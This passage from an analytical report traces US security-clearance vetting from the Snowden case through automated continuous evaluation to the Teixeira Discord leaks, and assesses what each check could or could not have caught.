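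| The committee's claim | The reply | How far the evidence settles it |
|---|---|---|
| He left the Army because of shin splints, not broken legs | Gellman says Army records show stress fractures in both shins | Gellman has the better source, since the committee relied on an NSA security official; neither confirms the training accident Snowden described |
| He never earned a high school equivalency diploma | Gellman read the state's test report and gives the diploma's number and date | The committee is almost certainly wrong, and mentions contrary evidence in a footnote; but Snowden's 2012 résumé said he had graduated from "Maryland High School" |
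| He was a junior technician at the CIA, not a "senior advisor" | Gellman says he handled classified technology in embassies and later advised CIA technical chiefs for Dell | They largely agree on his jobs but not on their importance; Wheeler accepts the complaint about résumé inflation |
| He "doctored" his performance evaluations | Gellman says he changed only the display, to demonstrate a security flaw with his supervisor's permission | The full review says he manipulated the font, which supports Gellman on the content; the permission is unconfirmed |
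| He stole the answers to an NSA employment test | Gellman doubts that he needed them but cannot rule it out | Unverifiable from public evidence |
| He failed training on the law behind some of the surveillance he disclosed | The Intercept notes that the committee does not say what he got wrong; emptywheel doubts the training officer's story | Unverifiable; he may have failed before he passed |
| He took 1.5 million documents | His lawyer, Ben Wizner, calls the figure "nonsensical"; Gellman says intelligence chiefs could only guess | He took a large cache, but the number is an estimate |
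| He has had contact with Russian intelligence since reaching Moscow | Snowden denies it | The committee's evidence is secret |
| He lied about epilepsy treatment to cover his trip to Hong Kong | Gellman agrees | Agreed |

Gellman rebuts several of the committee's charges, most convincingly the one about the diploma. The committee's errors there should make readers wary of claims for which it gives no public evidence. But some of the remaining charges bear on vetting. The NSA's hacking unit offered Snowden a job in 2012 based on a résumé that listed a high school graduation date and an exaggerated job title, both of which would have been easy to check.

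### Snowden's motives and complaints

Snowden says he wanted to inform the public. He has called James Clapper's March 2013 testimony to Congress his "breaking point". In it, Clapper, then the Director of National Intelligence, gave a misleading account of NSA surveillance.

Clapper's testimony cannot have first led Snowden to consider a leak, because he had already contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012 to arrange a secure way to send him documents, and the filmmaker Laura Poitras in January. According to Wheeler, Snowden has said that the downloads of July 2012 were part of his work transferring files. That could plausibly explain some of the copying, but not why he approached Greenwald. The testimony may still have settled a decision that he had been considering for months.

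Snowden also says he tried to raise the matter internally. He told the European Parliament in March 2014 that he had reported problematic programmes to "more than ten distinct officials". The committee asked the NSA for any such communications and found none. It did find three contacts on other subjects:

- the complaint to the CIA's inspector general in 2006, about management;
- a visit to an NSA compliance office in June 2012, about the training test;
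- an email to NSA lawyers in April 2013, asking whether executive orders rank equally with statutes.

The missing documents do not disprove his account, because spoken remarks may leave no record. The committee says none of his co-workers or supervisors recalled him questioning the legality or morality of surveillance, but this conflicts with its own report of the colleague who heard him say the government had overreached. After the leak, colleagues also had reason not to remember any warning they had ignored. He probably voiced doubts to at least one person, but it has not been proven that he took them to officials who could act.

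Snowden says he risked retaliation as a contractor. The committee replies that a 1998 law let contractors bring complaints to Congress, and that a Defense Department regulation protected him from reprisals. It concedes that the 1998 law did not explicitly forbid reprisals. Patrick Eddington, quoted by emptywheel, says the committee had blocked a 2012 attempt to extend whistleblower protections to intelligence contractors.

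Whatever the law allowed, an employee who thinks an official complaint will end his career has reason to keep his objections to himself.

### Would a complete file have changed the decision?

A complete file would have included the CIA's account of Snowden's counselling sessions, his trip home against orders and the entry that led to the agency's refusal. Colleagues from his earlier Dell posting could have added that he complained about his lack of access and tried to see information about the Iraq war that was outside his duties.

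Officials and reporters have been cautious about what difference a proper check would have made. The Journal reported that none of the individual errors suggested USIS had missed red flags, but that a proper check might have limited Snowden's career. ClearanceJobs' *It's Not Just an Investigation, It's Adjudication* reported that he would not necessarily have lost his clearance over the problems. King told his subcommittee that a proper investigation could have affected Snowden's clearance.

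The best evidence that the entry would have mattered is that the CIA had already seen it and turned him away. Adjudicators are also supposed to resolve doubts against the clearance holder. On the other hand, the CIA had treated him as a difficult junior officer, and by 2011 he had worked for Dell for two years, so an adjudicator might have settled for a warning. If the NSA had refused him, it would probably have been because of his conduct at the CIA, not because anyone foresaw a leak.

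His objection to surveillance was much harder to find. He gave his documents to journalists, so a bank search would not have revealed payments from a foreign service. Credit files and police records do not list people's opinions. A polygraph examiner could ask whether he had disclosed secrets, but a truthful "no" in early 2012 would not have shown what he might do a year later.

An investigator could have learned of his views from the colleague who had heard them. But the adjudicative guidelines have no heading for disagreement with government policy, and adding one would be a mistake. Suppose that 500 of an agency's 10,000 employees thought surveillance went too far and that one of the 500 would leak. Removing them all would stop the leaker, but the agency would also lose 499 loyal people. Employees would also learn to hide such opinions, much as Manning learned to hide her gender.

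As in Manning's case, controls on the documents would have worked whatever Snowden believed. The House Intelligence Committee thought three fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced what he took, or stopped him altogether: setting alerts for misuse of bulk downloading tools, disabling removable drives for staff who did not need them, and requiring a second person for transfers to such drives. After the leak, the NSA drew up a list of security improvements that included a two-person rule, but four items were still unfinished in August 2016.

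The committee also told the Director of National Intelligence to review whether vetting should look for different information to find leakers than to find traditional spies. It pressed for continuous evaluation of clearance holders, and for clearance flags to appear in the shared database almost immediately. More frequent checks of Snowden's credit and criminal records would have revealed nothing about his opinion of surveillance, but the NSA could have learned from a flag in that database in 2009 that the CIA had concerns about him.

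## From five-year reinvestigation to continuous vetting, 2005 to 2022

After Snowden's disclosures, the House Intelligence Committee pressed for continuous evaluation, in which computers check clearance holders' criminal, financial and other records between reinvestigations. The Defense Department had run its first trials of this in 2002, but it did not enrol all its clearance holders until October 2021. There is still little public evidence that the checks prevent leaks.

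### The first automated checks

PERSEREC, the Pentagon research centre behind the espionage database, built the department's system, ACES. *The Evolution of the Automated Continuous Evaluation System (ACES) for Personnel Security* (Herbig, Zimmerman and Chandler, 2013) traces it to work on credit reports that began in 1989. In the early 1990s clerks still sorted printed reports by hand.

Ames's arrest in 1994 drew attention to the finances of cleared employees. Moscow had paid him in cash, and he had made three cash transactions above $10,000, the level above which the Treasury keeps records. In 1995 PERSEREC arranged for the Defense Department to search these records automatically, and the department's investigators began doing so in 1996.

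PERSEREC then tried a wider search, starting in October 1998, that matched 18,000 people who had recently gone through background investigations against 15 databases. Banks had filed reports of suspicious activity on three of these people. Another 36 had not reported that the military discharged them for unsuitability. In three groups of clearance holders, 1.5% owed at least $500 in child support. An adjudicator would want to know all this, but most of it has little to do with espionage.

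In a second test, researchers checked what ACES would have flagged in 11,065 completed reinvestigations. They concluded that it could greatly reduce the number of cases needing a fuller investigation, with "practically no decrease" in the number of serious problems found. But the test counted only serious problems that investigators had already found. If a spy had fooled them, the test would have counted him as a clean case, and missing him would not have hurt ACES's results.

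The first working version of ACES ran from 2004 to 2009 and could start about 5,000 checks a week. Some data providers replied by post, so a batch could take several weeks. At that rate, ACES would have needed more than 13 years to check each of the department's roughly 3.5 million clearance holders once, which is longer than the reinvestigation cycle it was meant to supplement.

PERSEREC also argued that checks at irregular times would deter misconduct, because nobody could prepare for them. Herbig and colleagues cite John Walker, who was spying for Moscow and left the US Navy in the 1970s because he did not think he could pass his next reinvestigation. He went on selling secrets that he got from friends and relatives. His case shows the weakness of a fixed date, but he feared that his former wife would talk to an investigator, and a database search does not include an interview with her.

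In June 2008 President George W. Bush signed *Executive Order 13467*, which defined continuous evaluation as reviewing a cleared person's background, including through new database checks, "at any time during the period of eligibility". The definition didn't specify how often. Officials planned to have a government-wide system by the summer of 2010 and to drop reinvestigations altogether, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2017), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. They missed that date and several later ones.

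### What the Navy Yard shooting added

Aaron Alexis carried out the Washington Navy Yard shooting on September 16, 2013, three months after the first articles based on Snowden's documents. Snowden's case had raised questions about Top Secret access and leaks, but Alexis was violent and had only a Secret clearance, which agencies then reviewed every ten years.

*Security From Within* (2013), an independent review for the Department of Defense led by Paul Stockton, a former Pentagon official, and Eric Olson, a retired admiral, examined Alexis's clearance. Alexis had shot out a car's tyres in Seattle in 2004. When his background was investigated, Seattle police released only convictions to investigators, who relied on a court record and never learned about the gun. The Navy's adjudicators knew that Alexis had misled them on his questionnaire, but they cleared him anyway. He never needed the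 clearance while he was on active duty.

About five weeks before the shooting, Alexis behaved psychotically in front of Navy police, local police and co-workers. His supervisors heard about it, but the department had no system for judging how dangerous he was.

The reviewers used the case to argue for continuous evaluation, which it supports only in part. Automated checks might have picked up Alexis's earlier trouble with the police, which he had not fully reported to the Navy. But officers who talk to a disturbed man without arresting him create no arrest record for a computer to find. The reviewers' other proposals fit those last weeks better. They wanted teams of security, legal and medical staff to assess threats, and easier ways for colleagues and relatives to report concerns.

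The reviewers also recommended a new review whenever a clearance holder changed status, for example by leaving the military for a contractor. Alexis would have had one when he took the job that got him into the Navy Yard. They wanted fewer clearances as well. Alexis's employer had 444 cleared staff for contracts that needed 260. The reviewers proposed cutting Secret positions by 10%, but admitted that the cut had "little analytical basis" because the department had kept poor data on which jobs needed a clearance.

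President Obama had meanwhile ordered a 120-day review of vetting across the government, which produced OMB's *Suitability and Security Processes Review* (2014). The review made 37 recommendations, including faster adoption of continuous evaluation at every agency and clearance level. In March 2014 the Secretary of Defense ordered a series of pilot projects using ACES, according to a Department of Defense memorandum (2014).

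The review set a deadline of September 2014 for a first government-wide capability, which officials later moved to December 2016. The Defense Department went faster, beginning a larger pilot in October 2014 and enrolling 500,000 people by the end of 2016.

### From an alert to a decision

Continuous evaluation became a general requirement in January 2018, when Dan Coats, then Director of National Intelligence, signed *Security Executive Agent Directive 6* (2018). Agencies can run the checks themselves or get them from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) or another agency.

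According to Federal News Network, the full system covers seven kinds of data: criminal activity, terrorism, eligibility, suspicious financial activity, foreign travel, credit history and public records. The travel data could expose an unreported trip, such as Snowden's visit to India.

The directive leaves the frequency of each check to separate standards. The system must query some databases for new information, while others send it automatically. For example, the FBI's Rap Back service notifies an agency when police report the arrest of someone the agency has enrolled.

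Software then checks each new record against rules about what matters. Adjudicators, policy officials and counterintelligence experts wrote the rules for ACES. Rule writers deciding how large a debt should trigger an alert face the same trade-off as a polygraph examiner setting a passing score.

A person has to check each alert. In an early pilot at the Department of Homeland Security, an adjudicator checked whether previous investigations had already found the problem and whether a new one had merit. Under the 2018 directive, the investigating agency must make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to confirm that a damaging record belongs to the right person. If the problem is real and serious enough, investigators gather more facts and an adjudicator applies the usual guidelines. The agency can then work with the employee to reduce the risk, or suspend or revoke the clearance, according to the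 U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*.

Suppose an analyst with a Top Secret clearance passes a reinvestigation in January 2018. In March 2019 police arrest him for drunk driving, and he tells nobody at work.

| Stage | Five-year reinvestigation | Continuous vetting, fully running |
|---|---|---|
| News of the arrest | The agency probably learns of it from a police check in early 2023, almost four years later | The FBI sends a notice once the police have reported the arrest |
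| First check | An investigator compares the police record with the analyst's new questionnaire | An official confirms that the record is his and that the agency did not already know |
| Follow-up | Interviews and court records, as part of a review of his whole life since 2018 | Questions about the arrest, and about why he did not report it |
| Decision | An adjudicator weighs one old arrest, his silence and his conduct since | An adjudicator weighs one recent arrest and his silence |
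| Likely result | He keeps his clearance if nothing else has happened | A warning, or suspension if the inquiry finds a wider drinking problem |

With a Secret clearance, he could have gone almost nine years before the old system detected the arrest. If he had reported it himself, the agency would have known just as soon under either system.

A large new debt is harder to catch. A clearance holder's credit file will show a bank loan and any missed payments, and a foreclosure will appear in public records. But if he borrows from a friend, there may be no record. The old system could miss such a loan too, though an investigator might have heard about it from the friend.

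### The Army's test

The figures that officials cited most in 2014 came from a test on about 3,370 Army soldiers, civilian employees and contractors. According to ClearanceJobs' *OPM Releases Security Clearance Reform Report* (2014), an account of the government-wide review, 21.7% of them (about 730 people) had damaging information that they had not reported. About 100 people, or 3% of all those tested, had problems serious enough that the Army suspended or revoked their clearances.

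The Department of Defense's independent review had described the same test differently three months earlier. It said a private company working for the Army searched social media and found relevant information on at least 20% of the people. According to ODNI's preliminary analysis, none of the problems was disqualifying by itself.

The two accounts may describe different parts or stages of one project. According to the independent review, the Army's pilot used ACES to search 38 government and commercial sources, so the later figures could reflect criminal and financial records that the social media search did not cover. The Army may also have finished more of its follow-up by February. Whatever the explanation, it would be wrong to attribute the 3% to social media.

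The test is good evidence that self-reporting fails, because all these people had a duty to report such problems and about a fifth of them had not. It is weaker evidence of how common serious problems are, because the rate it found depends on how the Army chose the 3,370 people. If the 3% rate held across the 3.6 million people the department later enrolled, about 108,000 would have lost their clearances.

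The results are also about personal problems, and the published figures do not link any of them to espionage or leaks. Removing 100 people with serious problems might well reduce that risk. But the test had no comparison group, so it cannot show by how much, or how many of those people the next reinvestigation would have caught anyway.

The government has since adopted a better measure of what the automated checks add. *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*, a federal list of performance measures, includes the number of alerts that DCSA, the Pentagon's investigating agency, has assessed, and the share that neither the employee nor anyone else had already reported. If that share is high, the checks are finding things that people were keeping quiet. Even then, the share only indicates how early agencies learn about problems and doesn't show how many secrets they protect.

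### Finding problems sooner and preventing leaks

The House Intelligence Committee went further than this evidence allows when it said, in a report on the 2014 intelligence authorisation bill, that the agencies might have prevented Snowden's disclosures if they had continuously evaluated their staff. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows government secrecy, replied that the committee had not explained how. If Snowden was neither a spy nor after money, the group argued, none of the information the committee listed (foreign travel, foreign contacts, financial disclosures, and criminal and credit records) would have helped anyone anticipate what he did.

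That objection is largely right, but another provision of the 2018 directive addresses one failure in his case. Agencies must now keep the shared clearance databases up to date. They must also pass on information that could lead to someone losing a clearance to any other agency that has given that person access. Under such a rule, the CIA should have told the NSA about its concerns in 2009.

The checks would have worked much better on Ames. His cash transactions were on file, and software that flagged them could have prompted someone to ask about his wife's family money years earlier. Hanssen's savings account might also have triggered an alert if his bank had reported the deposits. The checks would have found little on Manning, because credit bureaus and police databases don't record an outburst inside an Army unit unless somebody reports it.

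Record checks also cannot detect intentions. A person who has decided to leak may have perfect credit and no arrests. The checks don't cover private online groups either, where only members can see what someone posts. Social media searches reach only what people make public, and the Department of Defense's reviewers found even that material hard to verify and filter.

The government could have measured prevention directly by comparing people enrolled early with similar people still waiting, but only a very large effect would have been detectable. If one clearance holder in 100,000 makes a serious disclosure each year, the 500,000 people enrolled by the end of 2016 would make five a year. If the checks prevented two of those, the remaining three could easily have been a chance result in a year without checks.

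In 2017 ODNI had no plan to measure even the simpler things, such as whether agencies ran the programme consistently and whether it identified risks effectively. GAO recommended that ODNI develop a plan. ODNI accepted the recommendation but disputed some of GAO's conclusions. The following year GAO put the whole clearance process on its list of high-risk government programmes, partly because it lacked performance measures.

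### Privacy, mistakes and silence

Clearance holders had reasons to dislike the new checks. ClearanceJobs warned its readers that the government could collect almost any public record about them, from a boat registration to a divorce. The Federation of American Scientists' *HPSCI Seeks "Continuous Evaluation" of Security-Cleared Employees* (2013) suggested that some people might leave cleared work to avoid the scrutiny. It also quoted an official who described plans to add "continuous monitoring", which would draw on many more sources in almost real time.

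Officials replied that access to secrets is a privilege and that applicants sign a release when they fill in the SF-86. The release is weak consent, since nobody can get a cleared job without signing it. Limits on how agencies use the data offer more protection. Under the 2018 directive, agencies may check only people who need a clearance or hold a sensitive position, must stop when those people leave, and generally may not keep information about anyone else. ODNI (2021) adds that its own system deletes the records it finds after delivering them. But the agency that requested them still has a copy.

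If people do leave, the agencies won't necessarily be safer, because someone who values his privacy may go to a private company, while a spy has good reason to put up with the checks.

Errors are a more practical worry. Two people can share a name, a bank can record a payment wrongly, and police can drop a charge without anyone updating the file. Even a false-match rate of one in 1,000 would affect 3,600 people across the Defense Department. The directive forbids agencies to act against someone solely on unverified information, and anyone who loses a clearance can ask for a review. But an employee can suffer before any formal decision. According to ExecutiveGov, contractors later complained that unresolved alerts had kept staff out of new posts.

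The checks' effect on what people are willing to report is less obvious. The Department of Defense's reviewers thought that self-reporting punishes candid employees and gives "a free pass to the deceitful or the unaware". They had heard many accounts of applicants lying about mental health treatment, and worried that the SF-86 question about it discouraged people from seeking help. Manning had faced a similar choice about whether to seek help.

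Automated checks could improve self-reporting of matters that leave a record. An employee who knows that the agency will hear about his arrest gains little by hiding it, and may gain something by reporting it first. But he still benefits from keeping quiet about depression, a grievance or a quarrel at work. Colleagues could also become less willing to report concerns if they assume that he is already being monitored automatically.

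The reviewers wanted the department to rely more on reports from colleagues and supervisors, protect the identity of people who report, and consider help as well as punishment. They pointed to the programme that vets staff who work with nuclear weapons, which depends heavily on such reports. They also warned that continuous evaluation must not discourage free speech. That risk is greatest with social media, where an official might mistake a political opinion for a security concern.

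### Replacing the reinvestigation

Under Coats's 2018 directive, continuous evaluation "supplements- but does not replace" the periodic reinvestigation. That position did not last, largely because of cost. In fiscal year 2012, 84% of the agencies GAO examined met the 195-day target for reinvestigations in at least three of the four quarters. By 2016 only 22% did. The Defense Department told GAO it could not afford both systems. It estimated that more frequent reinvestigations for some clearance holders would cost $1.8 billion over five years. The government's main investigation bureau was offering an early set of automated checks for $45 a person.

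Officials returned to the 2008 plan under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a government-wide reform of vetting. In their *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Fact Sheet*, ODNI and OPM told agencies to prepare to move from periodic reinvestigations to continuous vetting.

Officials introduced continuous vetting in stages. On October 1, 2021, DCSA announced that it had enrolled every Defense Department clearance holder, about 3.6 million people. Military Times' *All DoD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) reported that the agency would now hear immediately if one of them came under criminal investigation or lost a home to foreclosure. But at that stage, which officials called Trusted Workforce 1.25, full enrolment covered only crime, terrorism and eligibility, so for many of them the agency would not receive foreclosure alerts.

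DCSA spent the next year adding checks of credit, suspicious financial activity, foreign travel and public records. So in the first year of "continuous vetting", a clearance holder could have gone deep into debt without triggering an alert, although debt was one of the first things PERSEREC had programmed a computer to find. By 2022, DCSA had enrolled 2 million people in the wider set of checks and aimed to reach the next stage, Trusted Workforce 1.5, that autumn.

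The periodic reinvestigation did not formally end until June 2026, but continuous vetting was well on its way to replacing it by the end of 2022. Agencies were learning of arrests and debts much sooner, but they were giving up routine interviews with neighbours and other people who knew a Top Secret holder. Investigators had been required to find and question those people about every five years, though they often did it badly. Now the agency depends on them to come forward, unless an alert leads to interviews.

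## Jack Teixeira and clearance vetting since 2023

Jack Teixeira's colleagues noticed him taking an improper interest in intelligence as many as four times, but nobody gave security officials a full account. He was a computer technician at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts. From about February 2022 he posted classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to a group on the chat service Discord. By then the Pentagon had enrolled all its clearance holders in continuous vetting.

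Most of the detail comes from two official documents. The Air Force Inspector General's *Report of Investigation (S9691)* (2023) examined Teixeira's unit. The Justice Department's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023) argued for keeping him in jail until trial and so presents him in the worst light, but it draws on police reports, computer logs and Discord's records.

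### What the investigators found and whom they told

In March 2018, when Teixeira was 16, his high school suspended him after a classmate overheard him talking about Molotov cocktails and guns at the school and making racial threats. He said he had been talking about a video game, but other students told the police otherwise. Later that year the local police refused him a firearms identification card because of the remarks.

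Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and applied again for a firearms card that year and in 2020, when he told the police that his position of trust in the government was a reason to trust him with a gun. He did not yet have his Top Secret clearance, which adjudicators approved on June 29, 2021. When the FBI searched his bedroom in 2023, it found handguns, rifles, shotguns and an AK-style weapon in a locker about two feet from his bed.

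The Air Force Inspector General reported that the background investigation found "some negative information", but the summary does not specify what it was. The most likely candidates are the suspension and the refused card, since the police had records of both and investigators should have checked with them. This is an inference, because police do not always hand over everything they have, and they did not in Aaron Alexis's case.

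Adjudicators applied the whole-person concept and cleared Teixeira. If they knew about the school incident, the decision was defensible, because he had been 16, three years had passed, and many teenage boys say alarming things they never act on.

The Inspector General was more critical of how the information was shared afterwards. The investigating agency, DCSA, told Teixeira's wing that he had been cleared but did not pass on what it had found, because units do not routinely receive such details. There were signs that he could have been a candidate for closer monitoring. The Inspector General thought that the unit might also have acted faster on his later behaviour if it had known about his past.

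A supervisor who sees these details may hold an airman's worst day at school against him for years, even though the adjudicators decided that it should not count. Applicants might also be less candid if they knew their future boss would see their answers. The agency could avoid much of this by telling only the unit's security officer, but in this case that officer would also have needed to hear from Teixeira's supervisors.

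### What the questionnaire did not ask

Teixeira worried that clearance investigators would bring up his Discord account, according to a young woman who dated him and goes by the name Crow (O'Donnell, 2023, *Jack Teixeira Worried About a Security Clearance Investigation Discovering His Online Behavior*). She recalled racist talk on the server they shared, and talk of terrorism and killing government officials. She also said that he became less active there during the investigation.

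The questionnaire did not ask Teixeira which social media platforms he used or under what names. Investigators interview neighbours, co-workers and former classmates, but the people who knew him best were in a chat group. Crow could have told an investigator far more than any of his neighbours could, though she might not have talked.

Asking applicants for their usernames would help a little. Applicants with something to hide could omit an account, but they would risk prosecution for lying, and a friend might mention the account. Investigators might still be unable to read the posts, because federal rules from 2016 let them look at public social media but not ask for passwords, and Teixeira's server was private. Violent jokes and racist memes are also common enough in such groups that searching for them would flag many people who will never leak anything.

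Lee Tien, a lawyer at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, fears that Teixeira may be less unusual than he looks. He told Raw Story in *How the government's social media screening fails to flag extremists from within* that "the outlier is actually the norm, but no one can easily see that." If he is right, extremist talk would be a worse sign of a future leaker, because so many other clearance holders would talk the same way.

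### Continuous vetting had nothing to find

Teixeira began his first tour of full-time federal duty at Otis on October 1, 2021, the same day DCSA announced full enrolment in continuous vetting. He had held a clearance for three months, so he was almost certainly enrolled when he started posting secrets four months later.

Charlie Sowell, a former official who now runs a government contractor, asked Raw Story whether anything Teixeira did should have triggered an alert. Probably nothing did. The Air Force Inspector General's summary of what went wrong mentions no alert, and it is hard to think of a record that could have produced one. At the time, full enrolment covered only crime, terrorism and eligibility, and Teixeira's trouble with the school and the police was over before he received his clearance.

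The wider checks DCSA has added since would not have done much better. Nobody paid Teixeira for the documents. The Justice Department put his net worth before his arrest at about $19,000, roughly half of it in guns. Automated checks of his credit and foreign travel would have found nothing suspicious about a young man who lived with his mother and stepfather.

His posts were much more alarming. In November 2022 he wrote that if he had his way, he would kill a great many people, because it would be "culling the weak minded". In February 2023 he asked another user which rifle would be easy to fire from the back of an SUV, and described how he would carry out a shooting in a crowded area. An adjudicator who saw these messages would have had strong grounds to suspend his access even without knowing about the leaks.

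Larry Pfeiffer, a former CIA chief of staff, pointed out in Marine Corps Times' *Airman in Pentagon intel leak charged* (2023) that no intelligence or security agency routinely searched private forums. Secrets posted there could go unnoticed until somebody copied them to a more public site, which is how the government eventually learned about Teixeira's posts.

### Four incidents in seven months

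Teixeira had access to the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), a Top Secret network, because he helped maintain it. His work did not require him to read the intelligence on it. The table is based on the Inspector General's account of what his unit saw.

| Date | What he was doing | Who noticed | What they told him | What they wrote down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | Viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites | Someone in the unit, who informed his supervisor | No instruction recorded | Nothing |
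| September 15, 2022 | Viewing intelligence again and copying something onto a post-it note | A unit member | To shred the note, stop taking notes on classified information and stop research he had no need to do | A memorandum by his supervisor and another unit member |
| October 25, 2022 | Asking very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing, and trying to answer others with what seemed to be Top Secret information | Leaders who were at the briefing | To "cease and desist" from "deep dives" into intelligence | A second memorandum |
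| January 30, 2023 | Viewing intelligence again, despite both orders | A unit member, who informed his supervisor | No instruction recorded | A third memorandum |

Nobody checked what Teixeira had written on the note in September, or whether he shredded it. In October he told the leaders that his information was classified but also available from open sources. The Inspector General says the information was not believed to be public. Someone could have tested his claim by asking to see the source.

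After the January incident, more senior members of the squadron learned about three of the four episodes. They discussed them and then gave security officials what the Inspector General calls a "substantially minimized version". The officials did not receive the memoranda and did not open an inquiry. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* (2023) concluded that the unit seemed to have tried to play down how serious Teixeira's actions were.

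Teixeira kept looking at classified information after two direct orders to stop, which is a stronger warning sign than a single incident. One incident looks like curiosity, since he was interested in wars and had access to the network, and plenty of bored technicians would probably have looked too. Even without suspecting a leak, a supervisor could have seen that an airman who ignored orders about classified information should not have unsupervised access to it.

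Teixeira was already posting secrets before the first incident. At first he typed out paragraphs. In about January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents, which he took home because he worried that someone would catch him transcribing them at work. The rebukes may have added to that worry by showing him that colleagues were watching, but they left him free to find another method.

### Why three people did not report him

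The Air Force Inspector General found that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain understood their duty to report him to security officials and intentionally failed to do so. They feared that the officials might "overreact". The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure* reports no evidence that his supervisors knew he was disclosing anything.

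The feared overreaction would probably have been much the same as the correct response. The Inspector General wrote that a full report would likely have led security officials to restrict Teixeira's access to the systems and the building. His supervisors would then have lost a technician, perhaps for months, over what they seem to have regarded as a young man's excessive interest in the news. Master Sergeant Adkins had a similar reason to keep quiet about Chelsea Manning.

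Other people in the wing had better excuses. Air Force rules let staff report some security problems to a supervisor but required them to take others to a security official, depending on the classification level of the information. Some people honestly thought that telling the chain of command was enough. Many also believed that anyone with a clearance and a login could read anything they found on JWICS.

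The unit had encouraged that belief. It invited its computer specialists to weekly intelligence briefings, an effort called "know your why", to show them why the networks mattered. The Inspector General judged that the briefings gave them more highly classified information than they needed and made it harder to challenge anyone's need to know. The unit was therefore encouraging Teixeira's interest in intelligence while ordering him to restrain it.

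Teixeira was also awkward to discipline. He was on federal orders, so a squadron at Joint Base Andrews, near Washington, had to coordinate any punishment. Some witnesses said this took so long that supervisors preferred to give a spoken warning or write an informal memorandum. These memoranda recorded his behaviour without bringing it to anyone who could limit his access.

In *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*, Benjamin (2023) interprets the report as identifying this silence as the main contributing factor after Teixeira's own conduct. The timing partly supports this interpretation. A full report on September 15 could have ended Teixeira's access almost seven months before his arrest, and before he posted any photographs. But he had been posting since February, and the first incident anyone in the unit noticed was in July or August.

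A full report might not have been enough either. Leandro Aragoncillo's colleague at the FBI reported him the day she saw his search results, but the Bureau took eight months to audit his computer use.

### Night shifts, printers and logs

Teixeira worked nights in a crew of three. When there was no intelligence mission, the crew had the secure facility to themselves, and their main duties were to keep the heating and air conditioning running and answer the phones. They sometimes spent hours alone in different parts of the building. The unit didn't monitor what they printed and had no rules for printed material, so any of them could have printed a large number of classified documents without anyone noticing.

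Day-to-day security was lax as well. Inspectors who gathered feedback from 199 members of the wing heard that people followed one another through secure doors, left classified terminals unlocked and did not wear badges. About 80% thought their security training was ineffective. The wing's information security programme had done nothing meaningful before 2023.

The most useful evidence was in the computer logs. According to the Justice Department, an audit after Teixeira came under suspicion showed that from about February 2022 he had opened hundreds of classified documents unrelated to his job. The government therefore had a record of his reading from roughly the month he began to leak, at least five months before a colleague noticed anything.

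Since 2012, agencies had been required to monitor activity on their classified networks. The Air Force had a central office, the Counter-Insider Threat Hub, to combine monitoring data with reports from commanders, doctors, police and personnel staff. In Teixeira's case, the hub evidently had neither early reports nor the ability to spot unusual behaviour proactively. The Inspector General wrote that the two together would have let it use its full capabilities.

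An alert on computer technicians who read a lot of intelligence would have produced false positives at Otis, because the unit encouraged its technicians to take an interest in it. But a security officer could have resolved these with fairly little effort by asking each technician why he needed the documents. Teixeira would have had to invent an answer, which the officer could have checked against a list of hundreds of documents.

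### Punishment

The FBI arrested Teixeira on April 13, 2023, after copies of the documents spread online. He had told another user to "delete all messages", and agents found a smashed tablet, laptop and games console in a dumpster at his home. In May a judge ordered him to stay in jail until his trial (GBH, *Guardsman Jack Teixeira, Pentagon leak suspect, to remain jailed*, 2023).

Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024 to six counts of wilfully retaining and transmitting national defence information, and that November a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. His lawyers said he had wanted to educate his friends about world events. In 2025 a court-martial gave him a dishonourable discharge for obstructing justice.

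In September 2023, the Air National Guard began disciplining 15 other people, ranging in rank from staff sergeant to colonel, for dereliction of duty. Colonel Sean Riley lost command of the 102nd Intelligence Wing. Colonel Enrique Dovalo, who led the wing's intelligence group, received administrative action. The Air Force permanently removed two commanders it had already suspended and gave the group's intelligence mission to other units.

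These penalties may make other supervisors more willing to report. They could also make supervisors reluctant to write anything down, because a memorandum would be evidence that they knew of a problem. The Air Force also tried to address the confusion with clearer reporting guidance, stricter enforcement of need to know, and a formal handover of security information when people change posts.

### The Pentagon's review and a troubled computer system

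The Defense Department finished its own 45-day review in the summer of 2023. It found no "single point of failure" and said most people with clearances were trustworthy, according to O'Donnell. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, ordered the department to tighten its control of Top Secret documents, improve its records of who was assigned to secure rooms, and set up a joint office to oversee insider threat work and the monitoring of computer users. He also told officials to plan systems for detecting electronic devices in those rooms.

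Most of these measures protect documents and rooms, but not all of them would have stopped Teixeira. A device detector would not have caught him printing documents and photographing them at home, but controls on Top Secret paper could have.

DCSA was meanwhile having trouble with the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the computer system it is building to handle every stage of vetting, from the applicant's questionnaire to continuous checks. Officials had first expected it to be fully working in 2019, but GAO warned in 2023 that the programme had no reliable schedule or cost estimate.

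At a Senate Intelligence Committee (2024) hearing, one senator called the previous nine months of work on NBIS "literally" a disaster and said that without it the whole security clearance reform would crumble. He also gave the reformers some credit, noting that a Top Secret clearance had once taken about two years on average and that the government had since cut the case backlog to a steady 200,000 or so.

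The delay did not stop continuous vetting, because DCSA could run the checks on older systems. But GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (June 2024) recommended that the department strengthen the cybersecurity of those older background investigation systems. DCSA had taken over background investigations after hackers stole sensitive data on more than 22 million people from OPM in a breach discovered in 2015.

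A thief with access to vetting files can learn which officials are in debt, whose relatives live abroad and who has been treated for depression. This would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service choosing whom to approach. Continuous vetting is meant to find spies, but it constantly adds information to these files, which could help a foreign service recruit spies if the files are badly protected.

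DCSA still ended periodic reinvestigations in June 2026. Its wider checks are better at detecting debts and arrests, but they would make little difference in a case like Teixeira's, because he had neither.

### Polygraphs for people who talk to reporters

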